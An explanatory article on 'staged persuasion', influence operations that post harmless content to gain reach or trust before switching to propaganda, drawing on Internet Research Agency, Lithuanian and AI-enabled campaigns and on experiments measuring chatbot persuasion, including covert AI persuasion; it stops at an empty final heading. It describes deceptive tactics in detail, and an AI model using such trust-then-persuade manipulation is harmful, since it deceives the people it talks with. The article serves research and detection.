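# Building trust with harmless content before persuading: influence operations, AI systems and how to test for it

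## What does it mean to build trust first and persuade later?

In staged persuasion, a period of harmless or helpful contact comes before any attempt to change what people believe or do. One example is Army of Jesus, an Instagram account that belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that ran social media campaigns aimed at Americans with the support of the Russian state. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, examined posts that the platforms had given to the US Senate. The account's operators appear to have started in January 2015 with jokes about Kermit the Frog, moved on to memes from The Simpsons, and turned to prayers a year later. After that, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the memes often linked Jesus with Donald Trump's campaign and Satan with Hillary Clinton's.

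The account was part of an influence operation, an organised effort to shape what a public believes or does, usually one that hides who is behind it. The months of Kermit and Simpsons posts were the harmless phase, the first part of staged persuasion, before anyone argues for anything that serves the persuader's aim. The switch is when the persuader turns from harmless content to that aim. These terms describe an order of events, whether or not anybody planned it. A planned switch and an improvised one can produce the same sequence of posts. In this case, DiResta and colleagues thought it likely that the jokes had drawn too little engagement and that the operators changed the subject to keep the followers they already had.

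CISA's *Disinformation Stops With You* (2023), a leaflet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly describes how malicious influencers may attract followers with entertaining, uncontroversial posts and build trust before they share disinformation. The Week's *Here are Russian election meddlers' most popular Instagram posts* also gives attracting followers and building trust as the purpose of posts that were not openly political. Attracting followers is different from building trust, though, and harmless content has other uses.

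### Four jobs for harmless content

An operator can post harmless material to gather reach, to earn trust, to give cover against detection, or to crowd out politics.

Reach is the number of people who see an account's first political post after the switch, and it grows with the number of followers gained beforehand. Trust concerns whether months of jokes or prayers lead a reader to give that post more weight than the same post from a stranger. Suppose a political post changes the mind of one reader in a thousand, or 100 people in an audience of 100,000. An operator could raise that to 200 by doubling the audience or by keeping the same audience and doubling the post's effect on each reader. An investigator could not tell from the total alone which of the two happened.

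Reach and trust need different evidence. To show reach, an investigator needs the platform's counts of followers and views, and some sign that followers stayed after the switch to politics. It would also help to know that posting about politics from the start would have drawn fewer people. That can't be assumed, because DiResta and colleagues found that the agency's election posts on Facebook and Instagram had engagement rates similar to those of its other posts. Counts don't measure trust, so an investigator has to compare how people respond to the same message with and without the earlier contact. The Senate's data did not allow that comparison because it lacked follower growth over time, comments, and any record of how people had come to follow an account.

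Harmless content can serve as cover, hiding an account from moderators more than from readers. An account that only attacks one candidate stands out, while a page full of Bible verses looks like thousands of others. The Daily Beast noted that many of the Army of Jesus memes could have come from an ordinary online religious community. Evidence of this effect would be that accounts with harmless filler last longer before a platform removes them.

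The last use of harmless content is flooding, or posting so much entertainment and other apolitical material that political content is hard to find. In the days before the 2016 election, the agency's accounts aimed at Black Americans posted a great deal about Black culture and little about the vote, though they also openly called on people not to vote. DiResta and colleagues thought the apolitical posts may have been a distraction. Flooding doesn't require a later switch to political content, because it works as soon as people are reading about something else.

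Only reach and trust are steps towards changing a reader's beliefs. Cover can keep an account active long enough to take those steps, but it doesn't itself change the reader's opinion. A feed full of jokes is therefore weak evidence of staged persuasion, since an operator might post the same jokes for any of the four reasons.

### An audience or one person

An account that addresses an audience shows everyone the same posts. Followers may come to feel that they know whoever is behind it, a one-sided bond that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. The operator knows the followers mainly as a group, through likes and shares, and has to switch to persuasion for all of them at once. An agent that talks with one person can answer questions, draw on what that person said last week, and time the switch to suit them.

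This second setting, in which one agent talks with one person, is older than chatbots. The Internet Research Agency's staff ran some Twitter personas by hand and used them to form relationships with American citizens. DiResta and colleagues also concluded that the agency exploited the trust of its page audiences to recruit helpers, at least some of whom did not know what part they were playing. Each relationship took up an employee's time, most of which an AI system would save. American campaigns are experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), though this does not imply that they begin with a harmless phase.

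Evidence from one setting does not automatically apply to the other. We can't learn how a private conversation works from a meme page's million followers, or conclude that a meme page could win someone over because a chatbot did so with one user in a long exchange.

### Being liked and being right

The same argument can persuade more people when it comes from a source they trust. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles under different names. For example, some booklets attributed an article on atomic submarines to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed it to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one, although the students learned about as many facts either way. Four weeks later the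 gap had almost closed.

The main analysis rested on 61 students, and the design had no neutral source. Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to students rejecting what the distrusted sources wrote. An unknown meme page starts out closer to neutral than to *Pravda*, so the 16-point gap probably overstates what a harmless phase could add. The trusted sources also had established reputations before the experiment, rather than earning them during it.

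People can come to trust a source because they like it or because they have seen that it is often right. If a source is funny or warm, or seems to share their faith, they may extend that goodwill to what it says. Kermit jokes can build only trust based on liking, because a joke contains nothing that could turn out to be correct. A chatbot that gives good answers about tax forms for a month can build trust based on accuracy, and may also make people like it. Economists' reputation models, in which a liar gains by starting out honest, are about accuracy.

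Trust based on a track record and trust based on liking should behave differently after the switch to persuasion. A falsehood that people catch counts directly against the source's track record, but it need not make them like the source less. Liking may also persuade people without much thought about the argument. Chaiken (1980) contrasted the view that people process a message in detail with a "heuristic" view, in which much persuasion depends on simple rules. "I like this person, so they are probably right" would be such a rule.

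There is some experimental reason to distinguish liking an AI system from trusting its advice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026), an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations with varying degrees of warmth. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded, but warmth did not persuade people by increasing their trust. One experiment cannot establish whether this holds for friendships that last months. It does mean that researchers who find that users like an AI system have not shown that those users trust its advice.

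### How researchers measure persuasion

People choose which pages to follow, so a page's followers probably differed from non-followers before they read its posts. Simply comparing the two groups doesn't separate the page's effect from these existing differences. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people either to receive the persuasion or to join a control group that doesn't. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then the effect of the persuasion.

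*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47% of those who had read a human-written article arguing for it. The article raised agreement by 23 percentage points, but without the control group a careless reader might have attributed the full 47% to it.

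Studies of chatbots also usually ask people for their opinion beforehand. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Champion debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

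Hackenburg's points and Goldstein's measure slightly different things. Goldstein's count people, so his result means that 23 more in every hundred agreed. Hackenburg's are steps on a scale, averaged over all participants, so an average rise of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a tenth of them moved by 100 and the rest didn't move.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between group averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out people's answers are. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports results in both SDs and percentage points. One openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no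 policy question, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted them by 0.034 SD, or 1 point. The first effect is about 11 times the second in SDs, but 21 times in rounded percentage points. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

Follow-up surveys measure how long an effect lasts by asking the same people the same questions weeks or months later, but Noels and colleagues found that they are rare. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, between 36% and 42% of a chat's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again five to ten months later. The timing of the follow-up matters even more in studies of trust. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe a common pattern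 in which the effect of a credible source starts high and decays, while that of a less credible one starts low and stays flat. A late survey could therefore miss an advantage that the credible source had when people voted or bought something.

Many studies also ask people how much they trusted the persuader. Noels and colleagues classify these ratings as proxies for persuasion, because someone can find an AI system friendly and knowledgeable but remain unconvinced. The ratings could easily mislead researchers studying staged persuasion, since a harmless phase could raise trust week after week without making the later argument more persuasive.

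### Why one conversation cannot register a harmless phase

Most of the experiments described so far measure opinion before and after one message or one chat with an unfamiliar persuader. The persuader starts arguing almost at once, with no earlier contact, so these experiments cannot measure the influence that earlier contact might have.

Suppose an argument from a stranger moves opinion by 8 points, and the same argument from a chatbot that someone has used happily for a month moves it by 11. The month of harmless contact contributed 3 points. A single-conversation test would measure only the 8 points, however large its sample. Surveying people before and after the harmless month would also miss the effect, because nobody argues for anything during that time and opinion should not move. The effect appears only once the chatbot starts persuading, as a difference between people who had the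 earlier contact and people who did not.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that experiments with unfamiliar AI systems could either understate or overstate how persuasive those systems are. People might be easier to persuade once they use a system often, have seen it get things right, or have grown attached to it. But if people are good at noticing when a system is unreliable, experiments with an unfamiliar one give them no chance to do so and would overstate its power. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), who studied a single shopping session in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, acknowledge that repeated contact could strengthen the effect or make customers warier. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, leave to future work whether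 repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

A long-horizon evaluation could settle the question. This is a test that follows the same person and the same persuader over many sessions, including any switch from harmless content to persuasion. Data from repeated sessions has begun to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 turns of conversation and measures persuasion in each session, in response to the habit of measuring attitude change only once, at the end. Repeated sessions are not enough, however, because if an AI system argues its case from the first session onwards, there is no harmless phase and therefore no switch to measure.

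## Did past influence operations begin with harmless content?

Some past influence operations did begin with harmless content. The examples with the clearest dates are a few Instagram accounts that the Internet Research Agency ran from 2015 to 2017, but the operators may have changed the subject of these accounts only because the original one had failed. More often, the agency mixed harmless and political posts on the same page. On Twitter, its left-leaning accounts shifted from politics towards entertainment in the last weeks before the 2016 election.

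Most of the evidence comes from data that Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company gave to the US Senate: about 61,500 posts from 81 Facebook pages, 116,000 posts from 133 Instagram accounts and 10.4 million tweets from 3,841 Twitter accounts. DiResta and colleagues, who analysed the data, had to rely on the platforms to identify the agency's accounts. The Senate had also asked only for material from 1 January 2015 onwards, so the data may leave out the first months of the oldest accounts, which would best show whether they began with harmless content.

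### Army of Jesus

The first post that Facebook attributed to the Instagram account @army_of_jesus_ dates from 7 January 2015. Its early images of Kermit the Frog carried a different account name, @naughtykermit. On 27 August 2015, a post announced that Homer Simpson was taking over Kermit's page, with hashtags including #FunnyNews and #Politics. On 15 January 2016, after 915 posts, the operators started again with posts tagged #god, #bible and #trust.

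The early posts drew dozens of likes. On 2 March 2016, less than seven weeks after the first religious posts, a picture of Jesus drew 87,750 likes, more than any other Instagram post by the agency before the election. The operators posted the same picture again in June and got 84,469, the second-highest count. The account seems to have found its audience through religion, and the year of jokes probably contributed little beyond some leftover followers. If Army of Jesus had a harmless phase that attracted an audience, it began in January 2016 with the religious posts. Likes are a rough measure, though, and DiResta and colleagues thought that click farms, which sell fake engagement, might explain some of the agency's high numbers on Instagram.

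The first political posts are harder to date. Army of Jesus was one of several agency accounts that accused the government of murdering LaVoy Finicum, a rancher whom police shot dead in January 2016 during an armed occupation of a wildlife refuge in Oregon. If that post came soon after his death, followers saw political content within weeks of the first prayers.

The timing of the anti-Clinton memes is easier to narrow down on Facebook, where a sister page with the same name first posted on 23 September 2016, 46 days before the election. The Daily Beast's *Russian Trolls Didn’t Need Millions to Sow Chaos. They Had Jesus* describes posts with the words "Like for a Christian American" and later ones with "Like for Trump and Ignore for Hillary". In another meme, Satan and Jesus arm-wrestled over whether Clinton would win. At one point the page had some 217,000 likes. The Daily Beast gives the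 order of these posts but not their dates, but any harmless phase on the Facebook page that ended before the vote lasted less than seven weeks.

Later, in March and April 2017, the operators offered their audience free counselling for sexual addiction, posting the offer three times on Facebook and three times on Instagram. It drew 5,436 likes and 284 comments. DiResta and colleagues saw this as a way to collect secrets for blackmail. Trust would matter more than reach for this purpose, since few people would confess a sexual addiction to a page they had just come across. The Senate's data could not show whether anyone confessed.

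DiResta and colleagues noted that Facebook's staff may have attached the Kermit posts to the wrong account, or that Army of Jesus may only have reshared another account's images. But they pointed to similar changes elsewhere in the data. The account @liberty_rising posted humour under the label "Dummy News" for more than a year before it turned to libertarian politics and memes about Ron Paul, a former Republican presidential candidate. It had posted anti-Clinton memes alongside the jokes, so this earlier phase was not harmless.

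A third account, @_anonymous_news_, comes closer. It carried local news about Jackson, Mississippi, for almost exactly a year, until 27 May 2016. After a silence, it returned on 9 November, the day after the election, as an account about gun rights for Black Americans. It went silent again on 31 May 2017 and returned in July with a Guy Fawkes mask as its emblem. The regular dates made DiResta and colleagues suspect that the agency reviewed the account's performance each year, or that it had bought the account at the first change. Neither explanation implies a plan to win readers' trust with local news, since the agency would have been either repurposing a failing account or buying one that already had a harmless past.

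### Most pages found no audience

Of the agency's 81 Facebook pages, 33 had more than 1,000 followers. Nineteen of the 81 had almost no posts and only about 2,000 followers in total. The agency did better on Instagram, where about 40% of its accounts passed 10,000 followers and twelve passed 100,000.

Army of Jesus is famous partly because it succeeded, and a fair test of whether a harmless start helps a page grow would also have to count the pages that failed. There is no sign that politics put people off the agency's biggest pages. Stop All Invaders, an openly anti-immigration page, drew about 773,000 comments, the most of any agency page on Facebook. Heart of Texas, which mixed photographs of flowers with calls for Texas to secede, was the most shared.

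Heart of Texas was also more typical than Army of Jesus in how it combined harmless and political posts. On most pages, most posts encouraged pride in belonging to a group, such as Texans, Christians or veterans, and the operators mixed in political posts that matched the page's style. One meme for Christians showed Jesus in a Trump campaign hat. Only 7% of the agency's Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts mentioned Trump or Clinton by name.

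A page like this can post mostly harmless content on any given day without ever having had a period of only harmless posts. A new follower might see a political post within the first hour, and investigators can't identify a date when the page turned political. The harmless posts also continued after the political ones began. The agency's most-liked Instagram post, with 254,179 likes, went up seven months after the election and repeated an advertisement for a Black-owned leather goods company.

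### The 2018 takedown

On 5 November 2018, the day before the US midterm elections, Facebook shut down another set of accounts after a tip from law enforcement. It later put the total at 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six Facebook pages. About 1.25 million people had followed at least one of them. Facebook said only that the accounts "may have been connected" to the Internet Research Agency.

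*#TrollTracker*, an analysis by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes operators who posed as interest groups, built an audience and gradually added more divisive and political content. Some accounts were fan pages. One for the comedian John Oliver had over 95,000 followers, and one for the conservative commentator Tomi Lahren had almost 15,000. Others covered the actress Jennifer Lawrence and the musician Kid Rock, and none of their surviving posts were political. An account called @girlsbeerguns posted mostly about girls, beer and guns, with occasional complaints, such as one about Twitter's ban on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones.

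This looks like staged persuasion that was interrupted partway through, and DFRLab read it that way. Facebook had dated most of the accounts to late 2017 or later, which would fit an operation in its early stages. But Facebook had removed the accounts before DFRLab's analysts could look at them, so the analysts saw only what remained in web caches and other people's reposts, and could not follow any account from its first post to its last. They also based their reading on earlier Russian accounts that had used harmless posts to build an audience, so the 2018 case is not fully independent evidence of the pattern.

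Avoiding politics also doesn't seem to have drawn a bigger audience. The Lawrence and Kid Rock pages had the most harmless content but far fewer followers than the page about Oliver, a political comedian, though those two pages may just have been newer. DFRLab suggested that celebrity pages also make it easier to change political topics. An account devoted to Texan independence would look odd if it started posting about police violence, whereas a John Oliver fan page can move from one controversy to the next as he does.

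### Making friends on Twitter

An account can also build relationships for later use without posting harmless content. *Engaging with others*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tracked which users the agency's English-language Twitter accounts replied to and retweeted between 2015 and 2017. New accounts started by replying to prominent users in the communities they wanted to join. Over the first 1,000 tweets of a left- or right-leaning account, replies to outsiders fell from about 15% of its output to less than 5%.

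The accounts then grew until about August 2016, posting roughly half their own material and half retweets of outsiders. Average follower counts rose throughout this period. Median counts rose less, especially among the left-leaning accounts, so a minority of accounts probably made most of the gains. In September and October, retweets of outsiders rose to more than 90% of the left- and right-leaning accounts' posts. By May 2017 the operators had amplified over 100,000 accounts, mostly small ones whose owners already held the views the agency wanted to spread.

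The evidence of planning is better here than in the Army of Jesus record. Right-leaning accounts sent a second burst of replies in the summer of 2016, after the agency had added a new batch of these accounts, which suggests that operators used young accounts to reply to people, whatever the date. On 6 October 2016, left- and right-leaning accounts both began tweeting far more, and almost all of their tweets were now retweets of outsiders. Dozens of employees are unlikely to have made the same change on the same day without coordination.

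However, their plan was not quite staged persuasion. *Engaging with others* defines its periods by replies and retweets, not by subject, so an account could have argued about immigration from its first tweet and still have passed through every period. In the final period, the agency mainly amplified real people who already agreed, rather than trying to persuade followers in its own words.

### Entertainment as the last stage

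Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, found that the agency's left-leaning Twitter accounts shifted from political to harmless content as the election approached. If the harmless content was there to prepare an audience for politics, the shift should have gone the other way.

Some authoritarian governments use flooding at home, posting unrelated content to draw attention away from controversy. In China, government-affiliated users have done this with posts about Chinese history and inspirational quotes. During the 2014 protests in Venezuela, the government filled Twitter with posts unrelated to the opposition's complaints. Cirone and Hobbs started from these cases and asked whether the agency had tried flooding on Americans. Earlier research could easily have missed it, because most studies had searched the agency's tweets for political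 keywords and ignored the rest.

Cirone and Hobbs used the tweets that Twitter had released to the public and an existing classification of the accounts as left-leaning, right-leaning and so on. They first used software to find the main ways that the use of common words varied across the tweets. One pattern separated left from right, and another separated politics from entertainment, such as tweets about popular music. To check the result against human judgement, they drew a random sample of 900 tweets from June to November 2016, half from left-leaning accounts and half from right-leaning accounts. Three online workers sorted each tweet into politics and elections, social justice and race relations, entertainment, or unclear.

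Among the left-leaning accounts, the share of tweets about politics or social justice was 19 percentage points lower in October and November than in June to September (95% confidence interval: 10 to 28 points). Cirone and Hobbs describe this as a fall of about 30%, which implies a drop from a little over 60% of tweets to between 40% and 50%. The right-leaning accounts showed no significant change in their share of political tweets, but they tweeted more overall, so they posted more political tweets.

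The workers often disagreed about individual tweets, with agreement of about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to blur a difference between two periods, so it is unlikely to have produced a drop on one side only. The shift also appeared within individual accounts, so a change in which accounts were active cannot explain all of it.

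The timing also allows a more mundane explanation. In early October the same left-leaning accounts switched to mass retweeting, and an account that retweets hundreds of strangers repeats whatever those strangers are talking about. Right-leaning accounts made the same switch and kept posting about politics, but the Trump supporters they retweeted may have talked about little else that month. Cirone and Hobbs say that some of the behaviour could have been unintentional or uncoordinated, and that their data cannot separate distraction from the other motives or show what effect the posts had.

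They also looked for tweets that told people not to vote and found few. One possible reason is that open calls for a boycott risked getting an account deleted, while music videos did not. In the week before the election, about 35% of the right-leaning accounts' tweets contained words such as "vote" or "election", compared with slightly over 10% of the left-leaning accounts' tweets.

The end of the agency's campaign on Facebook and Instagram accounts aimed at Black Americans fits staged persuasion better. These accounts said little about the vote until the last days. DiResta and colleagues describe how the operators then turned the accounts' usual themes of alienation and police brutality into reasons not to vote, arguing that the country was not for Black people and that neither candidate cared about them. A reader who had followed such an account for a year had seen the premises many times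 before seeing the conclusion. However, posts about police brutality are hardly harmless content, unlike posts about Kermit, and one of the most direct posts against voting, on the account @afrokingdom_, got only 453 engagements.

### Telling the purposes apart

The different purposes of harmless content should leave different patterns over time.

| Purpose | What would support it | What would count against it |
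|---|---|---|
| Building an audience | Harmless posts come early, followers grow while they run, and the followers stay after the switch | Harmless posts increase once the account already has its audience |
| Flooding | Harmless posts surge when interest in politics peaks, and only in the group the operator wants to keep quiet | The surge is just as large among the operator's own side |
| Cover | Accounts with more harmless filler survive longer, and filler increases after a platform removes similar accounts | Filler makes no difference to how long an account lasts |
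| Profit | Posts lead to adverts, shops or paid links, and the subject follows the clicks | Operators keep posting on subjects that earn nothing |

By these tests, the left-leaning Twitter accounts of October 2016 look more like flooding than audience-building. But Cirone and Hobbs also confirmed that the agency had used apolitical content for recruitment earlier in the campaign, so one operation can use the same kind of post for different purposes at different times. In 2015, the agency's accounts with no clear ideology mentioned users outside the operation at extremely high rates, apparently to get Americans to follow them.

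It is hard to test whether the harmless content served as cover using the Senate's data, because the platforms did not say when they had deleted each account. Profit is also hard to rule out as a motive, even for a state-backed operation. The agency sold T-shirts and patriotic wall art through its Instagram accounts, but DiResta and colleagues had no sales figures. They pointed out that a shop also collects names, addresses and perhaps payment details, and that people who browse partisan merchandise make good targets for later advertising.

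An investigator also needs to know who owned an account at each stage. Some of the agency's Twitter bots had tweeted ordinary spam in 2013 and apparently came from commercial networks. The timeline of such an account would show years of harmless posts followed by political ones, although the people behind the political posts had nothing to do with the earlier ones.

### Money-making networks in 2020

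Profit and politics overlap much more than the Russian case suggests. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) examined 49 networks that hid who was behind them and posted about American politics on Facebook and Instagram. Thirteen had political aims, and 36 wanted money, usually by drawing people to websites where the operators earned from clicks. Meta, which owns both platforms, funded the study, supplied all the data and employed some of the authors, though academics had the final say over the text.

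Most earlier studies had to infer who saw such posts from who followed or mentioned the accounts, but Meta's records showed when a post had appeared on someone's screen. Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the US, or 15% of those active, and 3 million on Instagram, or 2%. On Facebook, the money-making networks reached 27.7 million people and the political ones reached 15.3 million. On Instagram, the money-making networks reached about 35,000 people and the political ones reached 2.9 million.

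The political and money-making networks reached similar people but posted less similar content. Compared with Facebook users in general, their viewers were older and more conservative, spent more time on the platform and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Politics and social issues made up 65% of the political networks' own Facebook posts and 32% of the money-making networks' posts. On Instagram the figures were 18% and 24%, so even the political networks posted mostly about other things there.

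A page with two harmless posts for every political one could therefore belong to a propagandist or to someone selling clicks, and its owner could also change. Appel and colleagues think it conceivable that people who build accounts for money later sell them or use them for politics, but they did not test this or whether any network had begun with harmless posts. One money-making group in Kosovo used a compromised comedy page instead of building an audience. Through that page and six fake accounts, it posted memes and links to sites that copied Fox News, and it reached about 10 million people.

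The study also gives a reason to doubt that trust in a page explains much of what these networks achieved on Facebook. The network with the widest reach was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that ran fake profiles on behalf of the conservative group Turning Point USA. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, while 13 million saw its posts because people outside the network reshared them. Most of those 13 million had no direct contact with the fake profiles, so they could not have come to trust them over months. Any trust they had was probably in the friend or group that reshared the post.

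A harmless phase could still have helped by winning over the people who reshared posts, who were fewer than 6% of the Facebook users exposed. The average Facebook viewer saw fewer than five posts from these networks in eight months, but 1% of active users accounted for 55% of all the views. On Instagram, the top 1% accounted for 96%. Any trust must therefore have built up mainly in that small group. The study could not determine whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

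### Shops and make-up artists in Lithuania

*Behind the propaganda* (Bakaitė, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster LRT, describes a more recent case from Lithuania, where Facebook groups for second-hand clothes and home fragrances suddenly began to post about government scandals. The report draws on work by Repsense, a Lithuanian company that tracks pro-Russian narratives on social media. On TikTok, Repsense identified make-up and lifestyle creators with large apolitical followings who had abruptly taken up political themes in line with Russia's.

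Unlike Army of Jesus, the make-up artists may well have been real people who posted tutorials simply because they wanted an audience for make-up. If someone later paid them to talk about politics, that person would have been using trust the artists had already earned, and no one need have planned the harmless years. Payment still seems to be only a suspicion, since Repsense hopes that mapping how messages spread will help the police trace the money. The report does not state how many creators changed, when they did so or how their followers reacted.

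The shop pages are also ambiguous. Repsense found adverts for everyday goods alongside scandal stories and attacks on public figures, which resembles the agency's mixed pages more than a harmless phase followed by a switch. According to *Russia is stepping up its information campaigns on social networks*, an assessment by Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD), Russian narratives increasingly circulate in disguise so that they seem to come from within Lithuanian society. A page called Home Fragrances could provide that disguise from its first day, without building trust first.

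A separate LRT investigation, *How bots mobilised opposition to Lithuania’s military plans*, describes a clearer shift from harmless to political content. A Facebook group carried adverts for local businesses for almost two years. Then, on 15 December, a post there opposed a planned military training area near Kapčiamiestis, warning that residents and animals would lose their homes. From the next day, similar posts appeared daily, sometimes several times a day, and profiles that looked fake shared material from pro-Russian activists.

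Unlike most of the other cases, this one has a known date for the switch and a long harmless period before it. But many people post in a Facebook group, so the adverts may have come from businesses seeking customers, and the campaigners may have arrived later, bought the group or taken it over. Two years of tyre adverts would also have done little to make anyone trust the group's opinion on defence, though they could have supplied the local audience that a campaign about a local training area needs.

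### Planned or improvised?

The order of the posts is the easiest thing to establish about these operations. A complete archive would show whether prayers came before attacks on Clinton, or adverts before a protest campaign. But the archives are rarely complete. The Senate's data may begin too late to include the first posts, and DFRLab and The Daily Beast both worked partly from the material that survived.

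The researchers cited here mostly inferred the operators' motives from posts and dates. An internal instruction to keep politics off a page until its followers trusted it would settle whether the sequence was planned. The evidence for planning is strongest where many accounts changed at once, as on 6 October 2016, and weakest where a single account drifted from one subject to another. The Daily Beast wrote that the agency had built a following for later use, which is a plausible reason for the sequence. DiResta and colleagues found an equally plausible one in poor engagement.

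The biggest gap in the evidence is operations that failed. Appel and colleagues had unusually full data, which included eight networks that reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook and sixteen that did so on Instagram. Few journalists would write about networks that small. Meta publishes its removals of political networks but often not those of other deceptive ones, and Cirone and Hobbs note that Twitter may have missed accounts that posted only entertainment. An account that posted jokes for a year, attracted no audience and closed would probably never be recorded as part of an influence operation. The known cases therefore make starting with harmless content look more successful than it was, because they leave out an unknown number of operations that ended before switching to persuasion.

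## Do influence operations that use AI work this way today?

Most of the AI-enabled operations that companies and researchers exposed in 2025 and 2026 show no sign of starting with harmless content. They went straight to politics, or got their credibility from an invented profession, copied research or an account somebody else had built up. A few came closer to staged persuasion. One firm wrote software that made fake accounts look like ordinary users before it used them, and an X account about Philippine culture stopped posting for about two years and later posted about American politics.

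Researchers had archives of the Internet Research Agency's posts. For these cases, much of the evidence comes instead from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see what operators typed into ChatGPT and Claude. This helps to show what an operator planned but reveals less about the audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the company loses sight of an operation once it goes live.

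### Straight to politics

The campaigns that operators handed to AI agents (programs that use software and complete tasks without constant prompting) show the least sign of building trust before persuading. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a September 2026 summary of a New York Times investigation, describes agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly filled them with false information about politics and current events. US intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

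One of the firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. Its agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's elections. A co-founder said the agents' comments had not been very successful. The co-founder also said the firm was doing defensive research and does not run influence campaigns.

A network on Telegram posted political comments under other people's harmless posts. *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025), by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes more than 500 accounts that posed as ordinary people and promoted pro-Russian views. In December 2024, a channel about migration from Latin America shared a video of a Peruvian police officer raiding a drug den in a Grinch costume. Within minutes, the accounts left 28 indignant comments about US policy and global priorities, some of which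 mentioned Ukraine. They also responded to a skincare advert with 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and US immigration policy.

Users complained about bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts. A persona that had chatted about skincare for a month might have drawn less suspicion. But the operators seem to have written their prompts around a fixed set of political themes, whatever the original post was about.

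Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, and found that the operations' AI content was plentiful and political but mostly low in quality. One of the nine, a pro-China network called Shadow Play, had at least 30 YouTube channels with a combined 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its videos promoted the claim that China was ahead of the US in technology and trade, so the network drew viewers with openly political content. It is less clear whether the videos persuaded anyone, because some had no comments and fake accounts had probably written many of the comments on others.

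### Credibility from a role

A fake journalist doesn't need followers, because a news outlet supplies the readers and the reputation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers an Iranian operation that relied on this. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), the operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the US–Iran war. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 articles under the fake journalists' names.

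These journalist personas had to win the trust of editors. They could have built up a track record, since an editor who has printed three pieces by someone may check the fourth less carefully. This would count as staged persuasion if they had started with neutral articles, but the known pitches were about the war.

The Russian operation in the same report did produce a lot of harmless material. Its front was the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The local staff it recruited did much of its research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians.

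Meanwhile, the operators were trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake clip in which an employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

Whether a fake recording is convincing depends on who seems to be speaking, so a listener in La Paz didn't need to have heard of the Social Research Center. The centre's harmless research therefore probably did little to make these clips convincing. The research looks more like cover, and the centre's own employees had the most reason to trust it as an institution.

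OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian operation, which used the International Burke Institute, a think tank supposedly based in Israel. The institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author had not known the site was using her name, and that others had died before the institute existed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, UNICEF denied being a partner.

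The institute published the copied articles alongside its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. The operators registered the website in February 2025 but, judging by the archived copies that Fortune checked, published nothing until October, so the site couldn't have been earning readers' trust in those months. OpenAI describes the articles and the index as parts of one effort to manufacture authority, without identifying a point at which the institute switched from one to the other.

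### Accounts with somebody else's past

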